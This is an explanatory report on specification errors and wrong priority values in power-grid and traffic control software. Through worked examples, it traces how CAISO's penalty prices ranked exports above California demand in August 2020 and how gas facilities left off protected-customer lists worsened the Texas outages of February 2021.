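# Specification errors in safety-critical control software: wrong priority values in power grids and traffic systems, and how hardware faults make them worse

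## Specification errors, priority values and hardware faults: the basic ideas

A specification error is a mistake in a system's requirements, so software that meets them still behaves unsafely. The computers that run power grids, traffic signals, railways and aircraft depend on rules, thresholds and rankings that engineers set before anyone writes the program. A mistake in one of these can remain in working software for years without causing harm because it affects the software's behaviour only in rare conditions, such as when a power line fails or a heatwave pushes up demand.

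Most of the documented grid cases involve conventional software, in which people wrote every rule. In such systems, artificial intelligence takes the form of learned components, the parts of a controller that get their behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. These components can contain the same kind of mistake, but nobody can find it by reading a document.

### Four things that can go wrong with a pump

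For example, a pump might drain a pit below an electrical substation. Power cables enter the pit 1.5 metres above the floor, and water must not reach them. A small controller reads a level sensor and starts the pump when the water rises to a threshold. A safe threshold would be 1.2 metres.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the requirements used an old drawing that showed the cables higher than they are, and specified that the pump should start at 2.0 metres. The programmer implements that requirement, and the tester confirms that the pump starts at 2.0 metres. Because of this specification error, the water will cover the cables by half a metre before the pump starts, even though the programmer and tester did their jobs correctly.

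A coding error occurs when a program departs from its requirements. For example, the requirements specify that a pump should run when the water is above 1.2 metres, but the programmer types "below", so the pump runs when the pit is dry and stops when it floods. Testing the program against the requirements exposes this error at once.

Many controllers store the threshold outside the program code as a configuration value, which is a number, list or option that changes how the program behaves and that staff can alter without touching the code. If the requirements specify 1.2 metres and the code is right, but a technician enters 2.1, that is a configuration error. If the technician had instead copied 2.0 metres from faulty requirements, the same setting would be wrong, but because of a specification error. An investigator needs the requirements to tell the two apart, so the distinction is less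 clear when nobody wrote the requirement down.

A hardware fault is a physical failure or disturbance, such as a broken line, a dead sensor or a corrupted memory bit. In the pit, the level sensor's float jams at half a metre, so the pump never starts, even though the requirements, code and setting are all correct. Power engineers use "fault" more narrowly than this report, which also counts disturbances. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) applies "fault" to conditions such as failed insulation or an unintended path for current, and uses "disturbance" for abnormal states that do not always call for immediate disconnection.

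If the pit also has a gravity drain that normally keeps the water below one metre, the faulty threshold of 2.0 metres does no harm, because the water never gets near it. But if roots block the drain, the water rises past the cables before the pump starts. With a threshold of 1.2 metres, the pump would start in time and the blocked drain would need only a minor repair.

### How a grid stays in balance

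The pump serves a single aim. A power grid has several, and they can conflict.

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment because the wires store almost no energy. Large rotating generators produce most of the electricity, and their shared speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens when supply exceeds demand. Operators keep spare generating capacity ready to make up a shortfall within seconds or minutes.

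Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place and needs local control. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, gives 5% either side of the nominal value as a typical limit. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between equipment and grid without doing net work. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats, and when one line goes out of service, its flow shifts immediately to the others.

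Generators and other large equipment disconnect automatically when voltage or frequency strays too far from normal for too long. This protects the equipment, but a power station that disconnects during a shortage makes the shortage worse.

Power grids are controlled on several time scales. A day ahead, a unit commitment program selects which power stations will run. On the day, an economic dispatch program sets each station's output every few minutes at the lowest cost that keeps the lines within their limits. Protective relays, which measure current and voltage locally, open circuit breakers in a fraction of a second.

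If supply still falls short, the last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do this automatically when the frequency drops steeply. In a slower emergency, the grid operator tells each utility how much demand to drop. The utility then chooses which circuits to cut, often rotating among them, and spares customers on a protected list.

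### The four forms of a priority value

Control software must have some basis for choosing which aim gives way when two conflict. A priority value is the configuration value or learned score that provides this basis.

The simplest priority value is a rank in a list. In October 2026 Pennsylvania's utility regulator advanced a draft order under which new data centres and other large users that have not secured enough electricity would be among the first to lose power in a shortage. The order would also keep them off the utilities' list of "critical loads", the customers protected from emergency cuts, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections*. In a study for the regulator, the estimated risk of shortages by 2030 was nearly six times the acceptable level, so the ranking could determine who actually loses power. A rank doesn't reflect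 amounts, so the higher entry takes precedence even if it gains very little and the lower one loses a great deal. In August 2020, market software in California ranked electricity exports above local demand.

A weighted sum takes account of amounts. Suppose a program chooses between two timing plans for a traffic signal by adding drivers' total waiting time to *w* times pedestrians' total waiting time and picking the plan with the lower result. Under plan A, drivers wait 400 seconds and pedestrians 300. Under plan B, drivers wait 520 and pedestrians 150. With *w* = 1, the totals are 700 and 670, so the program selects plan B. With *w* = 0.5, they are 550 and 595, so it selects plan A. The choice changes at *w* = 0.8, but an engineer cannot tell from that number alone which side of it is right for a junction used by many schoolchildren.

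Grid optimisers commonly use a penalty price, which is an artificial cost for breaking a constraint. If no plan can meet every limit, the optimiser breaks the constraint with the lowest penalty price first, where it would otherwise return no answer. Nobody actually pays these prices. They exist only to rank the constraints, so they are easy to mistake for an accounting detail.

The fourth form is a score that a learned component produces. A component in a self-driving car might rate each object ahead by how much harm a collision would do, and the car's planning software would compare the ratings. The component computes each rating from the current camera image instead of using a value an engineer entered for that object. Its ratings can be right for thousands of familiar objects and wrong for one that was rare in the training data. Engineers can also write scores by hand. Whatever its source,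 a value such as the damage score in Waymo's robotaxi software determines which hazard takes priority over another.

### Why a wrong ranking can lie unnoticed

A small example with invented figures shows the mechanism. A town needs 100 megawatts. A transmission line can safely bring in 80 megawatts at $40 per megawatt-hour, and a local generator can add up to 30 at $90. The optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest total of

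fuel cost + (*p*₁ × line overload) + (*p*₂ × demand left unserved),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are penalty prices. The engineers want the line to come first, because an overloaded line may fail and black out the whole town. The correct prices are therefore $4,000 for each megawatt-hour of overload and $1,500 for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand. The requirements have them the wrong way round.

On an ordinary day the optimiser takes 80 megawatts from the line and 20 from the generator, for $5,000 an hour. This plan breaks no constraint, so the optimiser multiplies both penalty prices by zero. The correct and swapped prices therefore give the same plan at the same cost, and nobody can detect the swap from records of normal operation, however long they are.

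Then the generator breaks down, leaving a shortage of 20 megawatts. The optimiser can only overload the line or cut off 20 megawatts of demand. Under the correct prices, the overload would cost $84,000 an hour and the cut $33,200, so the optimiser cuts demand and most of the town keeps its power. Under the swapped prices, the overload would cost $34,000 an hour and the cut $83,200, so the optimiser overloads the line.

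The breakdown removed the spare capacity that had let both aims succeed together, but left the software and its settings unchanged. Hardware faults often have this effect, because grids, railways and aircraft carry spare equipment so that aims need not compete, and a fault uses it up. Extreme demand can do the same even when every machine is working. A hardware fault can also affect the controller more directly, by giving it a false measurement or corrupting a stored value. If the two aims conflict for five hours in ten years, or about 87,600 hours, a test on a randomly chosen hour will almost certainly miss the conflict.

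Some wrong priority values are easier to notice. If the engineers had set the overload price at $30, the optimiser would have overloaded the line on the first ordinary day, because $40 for imported power plus the $30 penalty is less than $90 for local power. Staff would have a fair chance of spotting that. Weights also affect a system's behaviour more often than ranks do, because a busy junction requires a trade-off between drivers and pedestrians every few minutes. Wrong values stay hidden longest when they set the order of priority between two things nobody expects to give up.

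### Learned components in grids and traffic in 2026

Forecasting is the best established use of machine learning on the grid. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas load, runs two machine-learning tools, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both make forecasts for two hours, a day and a week ahead. Utilities and researchers also use machine learning to detect failing equipment and line faults. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) also lists uses in power generation, including bidding into electricity markets and running plants.

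The decisions themselves still rest mostly on conventional methods. Stewart and colleagues report that dispatch and unit commitment rely on mathematical programming and expert rules, and that the industry is cautious about fully autonomous optimisation by AI. Among the exceptions they give is a system used by the utility Entergy in Louisiana, which processes smart-meter data and automatically reroutes power, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. For its own real-time optimisation, ERCOT lists machine learning only as a possible way to speed up calculations that now limit how many cases it can study. Its conventional dispatch program has an older problem with wrong input data. ERCOT traced most anomalous market prices to such errors, and some of those anomalies could go undetected for more than six months.

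Protective relays have changed even less. Conventional protection compares measurements with fixed thresholds. Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of machine learning for protection and found high accuracy on simulated data but little validation under real conditions. Decision aids for control rooms are at a similar stage. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are jointly testing such tools in a laboratory control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding more of them.

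Much of this picture comes from the companies themselves, and regulators have only begun to check it. On 17 September 2026 New York ordered its electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days. The regulators' concerns included "misconfiguration errors", according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that the utilities must report twice a year. Connecticut's attorney general has asked for a similar review, saying that the extent of AI use by utilities there is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The companies may not have full answers either, since one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct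 what an AI system had read and done, or why.

In a February press release, the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but it published no method for the prediction. Its supporting claim that modern power networks rely on AI for real-time balancing goes well beyond what the Idaho laboratory and ERCOT describe.

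Most traffic signals follow timing plans that engineers calculate in advance, or written rules that extend a green light when a detector registers a waiting car. Adaptive systems recalculate the timings through the day, usually with conventional optimisation, and learned components mainly do supporting tasks such as counting vehicles on camera. Robotaxis depend far more on learned components, which pick out objects in the data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, predict how those objects will move, and help choose the car's path alongside rules that engineers wrote. An error in a robotaxi's planning can reach the steering and brakes in under a second, whereas an error in an electricity demand forecast usually passes through a dispatch program and a control room before it affects anyone.

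## California, August 2020: exports ranked above local demand

On 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ordered utilities to cut power to customers for the first time since 2001. CAISO runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for most of California. During the outages, its market software kept scheduling nearly 3,000 megawatts of exports because a penalty price ranked them above demand inside the state. Engineers had set the penalty prices by hand, and the ranking involved no learned components. How much the ranking contributed to the outages is disputed, since official investigators attributed them mainly to the heat and the state's planning rules.

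### From the day-ahead market to real time

CAISO starts scheduling the day before, in the day-ahead market, where power stations and importers offer electricity and utilities and exporters bid to buy it. In 2020 a bid could name any price from −$150 to $1,000 per megawatt-hour. A participant could also submit a self-schedule, giving a quantity but no price, and so in effect accept whatever price resulted. The program matches offers with bids at the lowest cost. A matched bid "clears", and the bidder holds a schedule for a particular hour of the next day.

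The day-ahead market balances what people bid, which may differ from what customers will use. If utilities bid for 97% of the demand that CAISO forecasts, the other 3% looks like spare electricity, and an exporter can buy it. The market also accepts virtual bids, which are purely financial. A trader with no power station can sell electricity day-ahead and buy it back in real time, hoping to profit from the price difference. Virtual sales can therefore lead the market to schedule exports that no physical supply supports.

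CAISO runs a second program, the residual unit commitment process, to catch this. It starts from the day-ahead schedules, replaces the utilities' bids with CAISO's own demand forecast, and looks for enough physical capacity to meet it. It can call up more power stations but cannot release any that the day-ahead market has already chosen. If supply still cannot cover both the forecast and the exports, the process is supposed to reduce the exports.

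Bids in the real-time market then close 75 minutes before each hour, and a few minutes later CAISO runs an hour-ahead program that fixes most imports and exports. Further programs adjust the schedules every 15 and 5 minutes and trade surplus electricity with neighbouring grids through the Western energy imbalance market. None of these programs disconnects a customer. When supply runs short, the program returns a schedule with a shortfall, and the operators either find more electricity or order the utilities to cut demand.

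### How penalty prices set the order of cuts

In *Penalty Prices and Scheduling Priorities in CAISO Market* (2020), presented to market participants that November, CAISO managers Fischer and Kalaskar and their colleagues explain that CAISO sets its penalty prices outside the range of genuine bids. The optimiser therefore uses up those bids before it adjusts a self-schedule, and then adjusts whatever has the lowest penalty price first.

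Suppose that 40,000 megawatts of supply must meet 39,000 of local demand and 3,000 of exports, so supply is 2,000 short. Let *e* be the exports that the optimiser cuts and *d* the local demand it leaves unserved. With a penalty price of $1,000 on exports and $1,200 on local demand, it minimises

1,000*e* + 1,200*d*, where *e* + *d* = 2,000.

Taking the whole shortage from exports costs $2.0 million an hour, splitting it equally costs $2.2 million, and taking it all from local demand costs $2.4 million. The optimiser therefore cuts exports by 2,000 megawatts, and Californians keep their electricity. If someone swaps the two prices, the optimiser instead cuts local demand by 2,000 megawatts and lets all 3,000 megawatts of exports flow. The total is still $2.0 million an hour, so an engineer can't detect the error from the cost.

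The size of the gap between the prices hardly matters. At $1,000 and $1,001 the optimiser would make the same choice, because cutting a megawatt from either group reduces the shortage by the same amount. Losses and line limits complicate this on a real network. The optimiser also cuts the lower-ranked group completely before it cuts any of the higher-ranked one. If the shortage grew to 3,500 megawatts under the correct prices, it would cut all the exports and then 500 megawatts of local demand.

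CAISO's real list distinguished two kinds of self-scheduled export. California requires its utilities to contract for power stations in advance, a system called resource adequacy. Exporters who could identify a power station outside those contracts received high priority, equal to local demand. All other exporters received low priority, because in a shortage their exports would draw on capacity that California's utilities had contracted for their own customers. The presentation listed these penalty prices, in dollars per megawatt-hour:

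| | Day-ahead market | Supply check, scheduling run | Supply check, pricing run | Real-time market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export already cleared day-ahead | – | – | – | 1,500 |
| Local demand | 1,800 | 1,600 | 250 | 1,450 |
| High-priority export | 1,800 | 1,600 | 250 | 1,450 |
| Low-priority export | 1,150 | 1,450 | 250 | 1,150 |

In the day-ahead market and in the scheduling run of the supply check, local demand ranked above low-priority exports, as the engineers intended. The real-time market kept that order for exports that traders first submitted in real time. But an export that had cleared the day before received a priority value of $1,500, $50 above local demand, whether or not a power station backed it. A low-priority export could therefore move above local demand overnight without any change in its physical supply.

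CAISO's tariff, the rulebook that federal regulators approve, protected day-ahead schedules in real time because buyers plan around them. A utility in Arizona that buys electricity on Thursday for Friday evening may not be able to replace it at an hour's notice. The engineers mistakenly gave this protection to every cleared export, including those that cleared only because the day-ahead market had overestimated the spare supply. This was a specification error because the software did exactly what the requirement said.

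The $1,500 figure was also hard to find. Fischer and colleagues marked it as a price that the software used but CAISO's operating manual did not list. They did not mark the $1,450 price for local demand this way. *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by CAISO's independent market monitor, labels the same exports $1,050 and $1,100 in its charts. Those prices would place the exports below local demand on the scale above, but the monitor states that they ranked above it. The labels may come from a different list of penalty prices. The presentation's figures are the better guide because the prices for exports and local demand appear in one table and match the presentation's worked examples.

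### Why the supply check passed the exports

An earlier software change had weakened the supply check, which should have removed exports without physical supply before they reached the real-time market.

Each of CAISO's markets solves its optimisation twice. The first, the scheduling run, uses the penalty prices to determine which schedules to cut. The resulting prices make little economic sense, because a shortage could set the market price at $1,450 even if nobody had bid that much. The second, the pricing run, therefore replaces the penalty prices with values based on the limits for actual bids.

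The two runs usually agree on quantities. In one example from Fischer and colleagues, a power station's owner wants it to run at any price, but the line beside it can carry only 80 megawatts. The scheduling run cuts the station to 80 megawatts and produces a price of −$250, the station's penalty price. The pricing run substitutes a bid floor of −$30 and keeps quantities very close to the first result, so the station still produces 80 megawatts and the price becomes −$30. In tight conditions, when several penalty prices apply at once, the two runs can produce different quantities because the pricing run no longer enforces the order of priority.

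CAISO had earlier adopted a policy of taking both schedules and prices from the pricing run so that the two would not contradict each other, mainly in the averaged prices it calculates for large areas and trading hubs. For consistency, it applied the policy to all its markets, including the supply check. This brought little benefit there, because those averaged prices are not financially binding in the supply check, and it removed the check's ranking.

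In another example from the presentation, physical supply is 500 megawatts, forecast demand is 450, and a low-priority export of 100 has cleared the day-ahead market, leaving a shortage of 50. In the scheduling run, cutting the export by 50 megawatts costs 50 × $1,450 = $72,500, while leaving demand short by the same amount costs 50 × $1,600 = $80,000, so the program cuts the export. In the pricing run, every megawatt of shortfall costs $250, so either choice costs $12,500, and the program can keep the full export and record a supply shortage for Californians instead. An automatic check for ties between penalty prices could have flagged the problem before any heatwave.

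CAISO had to repair both the supply check and the link to the real-time market, because either fault alone could let an unsupported export outrank local demand. Before 5 September, if the check reduced a cleared export and the trader submitted no new bid, CAISO's bidding system created a real-time self-schedule for the full day-ahead amount. Fischer and colleagues give the example of an export that cleared for 100 megawatts and that the check then reduced to zero. It still entered the real-time market at 100 megawatts, with a penalty price of $1,500.

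### The evenings of 14 and 15 August

Temperatures ran 15 to 30 degrees Fahrenheit above normal, according to the *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* by WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid. Demand reached record levels across the region, so California's neighbours were short of electricity too.

On Friday 14 August, demand in California peaked at about 46,750 megawatts, roughly 1,000 above the day-ahead forecast. For the hour from 6 to 7 pm, utilities had bought 97% of forecast demand in the day-ahead market, which left 1,527 megawatts to cover in real time, plus any demand above the forecast. On Saturday they had bought 94%, which left 2,866 megawatts. Both gaps came as solar output was fading and demand was still high.

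Hardware faults removed what little spare capacity there was. Bad weather had forced a transmission outage that cut import capacity from the Pacific Northwest by about 650 megawatts. Several large gas-fired units then failed on both days, and CAISO's market monitor counted those failures among the triggers of the cuts. They did harm because they were sudden and almost nothing was available to replace the lost units. The total gas capacity out of service was not unusual for a summer day. It was about 12% during Friday's cuts, and nearly half of that was output that gas plants normally lose in very hot weather.

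On Friday evening CAISO ordered utilities to cut about 1,000 megawatts of demand, and they began restoring power after about an hour. On Saturday it declared its highest level of emergency at 6:28 pm and ordered a cut of 500 megawatts. It cancelled that order 20 minutes later, when wind output rose by more than 500 megawatts, according to the *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) by FERC, the federal energy regulator. Each utility chose which circuits to disconnect, the step that went wrong in Texas the following February. The utilities reportedly cut more demand, and for longer, than CAISO had asked. More than 800,000 people lost power over the two days, according to NBC Bay Area.

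In each of the three hours with power cuts, close to 3,000 megawatts of exports without capacity contracts had a higher real-time priority than local demand. That was about three times the cut that CAISO ordered on Friday and six times the cut on Saturday. After the day-ahead market had closed, CAISO reduced exports by only about 90 megawatts on Friday and 30 on Saturday.

### The September fix

CAISO dealt with the immediate danger before correcting the software. On Sunday 16 August it announced it would suspend virtual bidding, starting with deliveries on Tuesday 18 August, when it expected demand above 50,000 megawatts. It also warned exporters that if it had to cut power to Californians on Monday, it might cut exports as well.

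The market monitor reran the day-ahead software without the virtual bids to measure their effect. On Friday 14 August, the bids had mainly helped more local demand to clear, whereas on Monday 17 August they had allowed more exports to clear. The 14 August result weakens any claim that financial traders drove the exports on the first evening of cuts. On 18 August, with virtual bidding suspended, traders submitted more export bids than on any other day in the period, but far fewer cleared.

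CAISO allowed virtual bidding again for 22 August, although it had not yet fixed the faults in the supply check and the real-time schedules. The market monitor agreed because the heat had eased, which reduced the danger from the wrong ranking.

CAISO made the repair through an emergency change to its operating manual, which took effect on 5 September, before another heatwave over the Labor Day weekend. The supply check now took its schedules from the scheduling run, where the order of penalty prices still applied. In real time, an export kept its day-ahead priority only for the quantity the supply check had confirmed. A trader could resubmit the rest, but at a priority below local demand.

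Exports fell quickly. Over the weekend, in most of the hours between 4 and 8 pm, the supply check removed almost all the exports that had cleared day-ahead. Traders resubmitted many of them in real time, and more than half of the reduced schedules went ahead, this time because there was enough electricity for them in the real-time market. Even so, exports in the hour-ahead program were up to 1,500 megawatts below the amounts cleared day-ahead. Traders also offered fewer exports each day from 5 to 7 September.

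CAISO did not cut power to any customers that weekend, though demand came close to the levels of 14 and 18 August and the contracted power stations again offered too little to cover demand and reserves in most of the peak evening hours. The market monitor believed that the changes had played a key role in improving supply. But market conditions differed from those in August, and CAISO and others had taken further steps to avoid cuts, so the weekend does not show how much the changes contributed. California had also avoided further cuts on 17 to 19 August, before the repair. The governor and state agencies had asked residents to use less electricity, and residents used much less than CAISO had forecast.

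### How much of the blame the ranking deserves

CAISO and two state agencies, the Public Utilities Commission and the Energy Commission, investigated the outages together. Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (CAISO, 2020) found "no single root cause" and listed first an extreme heat storm that had pushed demand beyond what the state plans for. The Public Utilities Commission announced the final version on 13 January 2021 (CPUC, 2021). According to Utility Dive, the final version largely repeated the preliminary findings, naming heat, outdated planning targets and market practices that had made the shortage worse.

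California had planned for too little evening capacity. It required its utilities to contract for the peak demand expected in an average year plus 15%, but the August heat pushed demand above that target. The rules also credited solar and wind farms with about 4,300 megawatts, based on sunnier hours. In the early evenings of 14 and 15 August, they produced on average 2,490 megawatts less than that. The rules counted another 1,847 megawatts from customers paid to use less electricity in an emergency, but over a third of that was unavailable when CAISO needed it. With enough evening capacity, California could have supplied the exports as well as local demand, and the error in their ranking would have stayed hidden for longer.

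Critics gave the exports more weight. Loretta Lynch, a former president of the Public Utilities Commission, told NBC Bay Area that CAISO's managers knew about the heatwave and still let 4,000 megawatts leave the state. She has a strong case on simple arithmetic, because the exports with excess priority far exceeded the demand that CAISO cut.

Cancelling 3,000 megawatts of exports would have gained California less than 3,000 megawatts, because some of the electricity was already coming back. During the cuts, CAISO received an average of 1,346 megawatts on Friday and 530 on Saturday through the Western energy imbalance market. Most of the electricity it received through this market during the evening peaks came from grids in Nevada and Arizona that had bought the exports. If CAISO had cancelled the sales, those grids would have had less to send back.

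Cancelling an export can also reduce imports on the same route. Suppose a line can carry a net 1,000 megawatts into California, and traders have scheduled 1,500 in and 500 out. If CAISO cancels the 500 going out, the 1,500 coming in exceeds the limit and must fall to 1,000, so California still receives a net 1,000 megawatts.

The joint investigators gave this as one reason why operators rarely cut exports by hand, though they have the authority. Operators would also have needed a list of individual exports and their priorities, ready to use in a fast-moving emergency. Neighbouring grids would have needed warning, or the cuts could have pushed them into emergencies of their own. CAISO was also asking those neighbours for emergency electricity, and they might have refused if it had just broken its contracts with them. The investigators accepted that cutting exports might not have solved the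 problem.

It is also unclear how many exports a sound supply check would have stopped on those two evenings. The market monitor found that the contracted power stations could not support the self-scheduled exports at the peak on any day of the August heatwave. With offers from other power stations and importers added, there was enough supply in almost every hour except on 17 and 18 August. Congested lines may have put some of those offers out of reach, so the usable supply may have been lower. But if the check could have found enough supply on Thursday for Friday's exports, it would have confirmed them. They would then still have had priority over local demand when the gas units failed on Friday evening, and the September repair alone would not have protected customers on 14 August.

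On the available evidence, the wrong ranking made the shortage worse and probably enlarged the cuts, but nobody has shown that the outages would not have happened without it. The case that they depended on the ranking is weakest for Friday, when CAISO needed 1,000 megawatts and supply was short across the region. Saturday's cut was half as large and lasted about 20 minutes, so even a modest net reduction in exports might have avoided it. Repairing the damaged transmission route from the Pacific Northwest might also have avoided it, because the route had lost more capacity than was cut on Saturday.

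### The order that CAISO proposed in 2021

The September change reduced the number of exports that could outrank local demand, but exports that passed the supply check still had priority over it in real time. In April 2021, CAISO asked the federal regulator to change this, calling the existing result "unintended and unjustifiable" in its *Tariff Amendment to Implement Market Enhancements for Summer 2021*.

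CAISO proposed giving local demand and high-priority exports equal top priority. Low-priority exports that had cleared day-ahead and passed the supply check would come next, followed by low-priority exports that traders first submitted in real time. Exporters would still gain by planning ahead, but no longer at the expense of local customers. CAISO asked for the new order to take effect by 15 July 2021.

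CAISO also wanted to make high priority harder to claim. Under the existing rules, an export could keep its rank after the power station supplying it had broken down, leaving CAISO to supply it from everyone else's capacity. Under the new rules, the station would have to be under contract to a utility outside CAISO's area, able to deliver the full amount for the whole hour, and offered in the real-time market. If part of a station failed, its owner would have to tell CAISO which contracts were affected, so that the export could be reduced along with the supply.

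While preparing the filing, CAISO dealt with a similar problem that had not yet caused harm. Some traders use California's lines only to carry electricity through the state, from one neighbour to another. The tariff gave these transfers no general ranking, but transfers that cleared day-ahead took precedence over local demand because the software combined its penalty prices with a rule that kept the incoming and outgoing halves equal. Few traders had used such transfers during the August cuts, but CAISO expected more to do so in 2021, when the transfers could have crowded out imports meant for Californians. It proposed a temporary rule, lasting until 31 May 2022, that would rank a transfer equally with local demand only if it had a firm contract to supply a utility outside CAISO's area for the whole calendar month, and firm transmission to the border in that month's peak hours. The trader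 would have to notify CAISO 45 days before the month began.

Powerex (2021), a Canadian electricity trader, accepted the new export ranking but objected to the rule on transfers. It argued that a buyer who has arranged supply in advance from a physical power station should be able to rely on that supply even when California is short of power. It complained that the proposal applied this principle only to power stations inside CAISO's area.

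## Texas, February 2021: gas facilities left off the protected list

Six months after California's outages, a much larger shortage in Texas exposed a mistake in the lists utilities kept of customers whose power they should not cut. These lists were a different kind of ranking from the penalty price California had used for exports. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators later surveyed were not on them. From 15 to 18 February 2021, utilities cut power to some of these sites while power stations were running short of gas. People compiled the lists by hand, without machine learning. Frozen equipment caused most of the damage, and the missing entries added to it, but nobody has been able to measure by how much.

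### How utilities choose whom to cut

When ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, orders power cuts, utilities disconnect whole circuits. A circuit is a line from a substation that supplies a neighbourhood or a stretch of countryside, so protecting a hospital also protects the houses and shops on its line.

The main source on these arrangements, and on the outages as a whole, is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards. Texas utilities protected circuits supplying critical customers such as hospitals, police stations, waterworks and people on life-sustaining equipment at home. They also had to fit automatic underfrequency relays to circuits carrying at least 25% of demand. These relays disconnect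 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, 15% in total at 58.9 and 25% at 58.5, typically within half a second. Utilities try to keep the relay circuits out of ordinary outages, because a circuit that is already off can't be disconnected to stop a sudden fall in frequency. They rotate outages among the remaining circuits.

Suppose protected circuits carry 40% of a utility's demand and relay circuits carry 25%, which leaves 35% to rotate. The 40% and 35% shares are invented for this example. If ERCOT orders a 14% cut, each rotating circuit is off 40% of the time. At 28%, each is off 80% of the time, and the rotation has nearly stopped. ERCOT's actual orders ranged from 14% to 28% of its peak demand. The utilities had planned for far smaller cuts. They struggled to rotate the outages and had to use some of the relay circuits as well.

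The list of critical customers is a priority ranking that staff enter as data, so a gas plant that nobody has registered gets the same priority as an ordinary business.

Under the Texas rules, a gas pipeline facility could become an industrial critical customer only if it notified its utility. If nobody applied, the utility correctly recorded the site as unprotected. The main mistake was therefore a specification error, because the grid's fuel supply depended on these sites but the requirements left their protection to voluntary paperwork. If an eligible company knew about the form and forgot to send it, the mistake was closer to a configuration error.

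### From frozen wells to further power cuts

Gas wells also bring up water, which can freeze in a hard frost and block the equipment. Production in Texas and neighbouring states began to fall around 7 February. By 14 February, output from the wells the inquiry sampled was more than 30% below its level at the start of the month. Processing plants, which separate liquids from the raw gas before it enters the pipelines, were handling less than half their earlier volume.

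Power stations froze too. Many in the South stand in the open air so that they don't overheat in summer, and ice easily blocks their thin sensing lines. At one coal unit, frozen lines gave a false reading of high water in the boiler, and the unit shut down while producing 577 megawatts.

On the evening of Sunday 14 February, electric heating pushed ERCOT's demand to a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. From about 10 pm, the grid lost another 6,000 megawatts of generation in three hours, mostly to freezing. ERCOT ordered the first power cut, of 1,000 megawatts, at 1:20 am. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. Protective settings allowed generators to disconnect if it stayed there for nine minutes, which would have removed about 17,000 megawatts and potentially blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. The operators raised the frequency above that level after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. By 2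 am they had ordered cuts of 10,500 megawatts, without time to check what each circuit supplied.

Some of those circuits supplied gas wells and processing plants. When these sites lost power, less gas reached the pipelines, though stored gas delayed the effect on power stations. Fuel problems were keeping about 2,400 megawatts of ERCOT's capacity out of service at midnight on Sunday, and about 6,700 megawatts by 5 pm on Tuesday. With each further loss of generation, ERCOT had to cut more demand, and without correct lists the utilities could cut power to still more gas sites.

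A loop like this amplifies a shortage without necessarily running out of control. Suppose that every 1,000 megawatts of cuts disables enough gas equipment to stop another 100 megawatts of generation. An initial shortage of 10,000 megawatts then leads to further losses of 1,000, 100, 10 and so on. If *r* is the generation lost for each megawatt cut, the total is

10,000 ÷ (1 − *r*),

or about 11,100 megawatts when *r* = 0.1. If *r* were 0.5, the shortage would double. Nobody knows the real value for Texas, and it would have changed from hour to hour, depending on which circuits were off.

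The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts on Monday evening. With smaller cuts in neighbouring regions, the total was 23,418 megawatts, the largest controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

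### How much damage the missing entries did

Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, the inquiry counted 4,124 cases in which a generator shut down, reduced its output or failed to start. It attributed 44.2% to freezing, 31.4% to fuel problems and 21% to mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell. Most of the fuel problems were shortages of natural gas, which accounted for 27.3% of all cases.

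Leaving gas facilities off the protected list could affect only the gas shortages, and most of those had other causes. FERC and NERC attributed 58% of the fall in gas production to freezing and weather, including wells that companies closed in advance to protect them and icy roads that kept repair crews away. They attributed 23.5% to loss of electrical power, though their report gives 21.5% elsewhere. On 17 February, when production was lowest, the share was about 21%.

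Even this share overstates the effect of load shedding, because the storm also brought down power lines and the inquiry could not separate the two causes. In the Haynesville gas field, companies blamed power outages for 77% of the processing losses on 19 February, when ERCOT and its neighbours had already ended their ordered cuts. Storm damage and slow reconnection must explain at least some of those losses.

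The order of events also limits how much of the fuel shortage can be blamed on power cuts to gas sites, since 60% of the gas-fired generators that ran short of fuel did so before anyone shed load. Most pipelines kept running, because their compressors burn gas and their major sites have backup power. Between midnight on Sunday and Tuesday afternoon, ERCOT's generation losses from fuel problems grew by about 4,300 megawatts. Even if power cuts to gas sites had caused all of that growth, it would equal only about a fifth of the 20,000 megawatts of load shed at the worst point. The comparison is rough, since power cuts could also have delayed the recovery of generators that were already short of gas.

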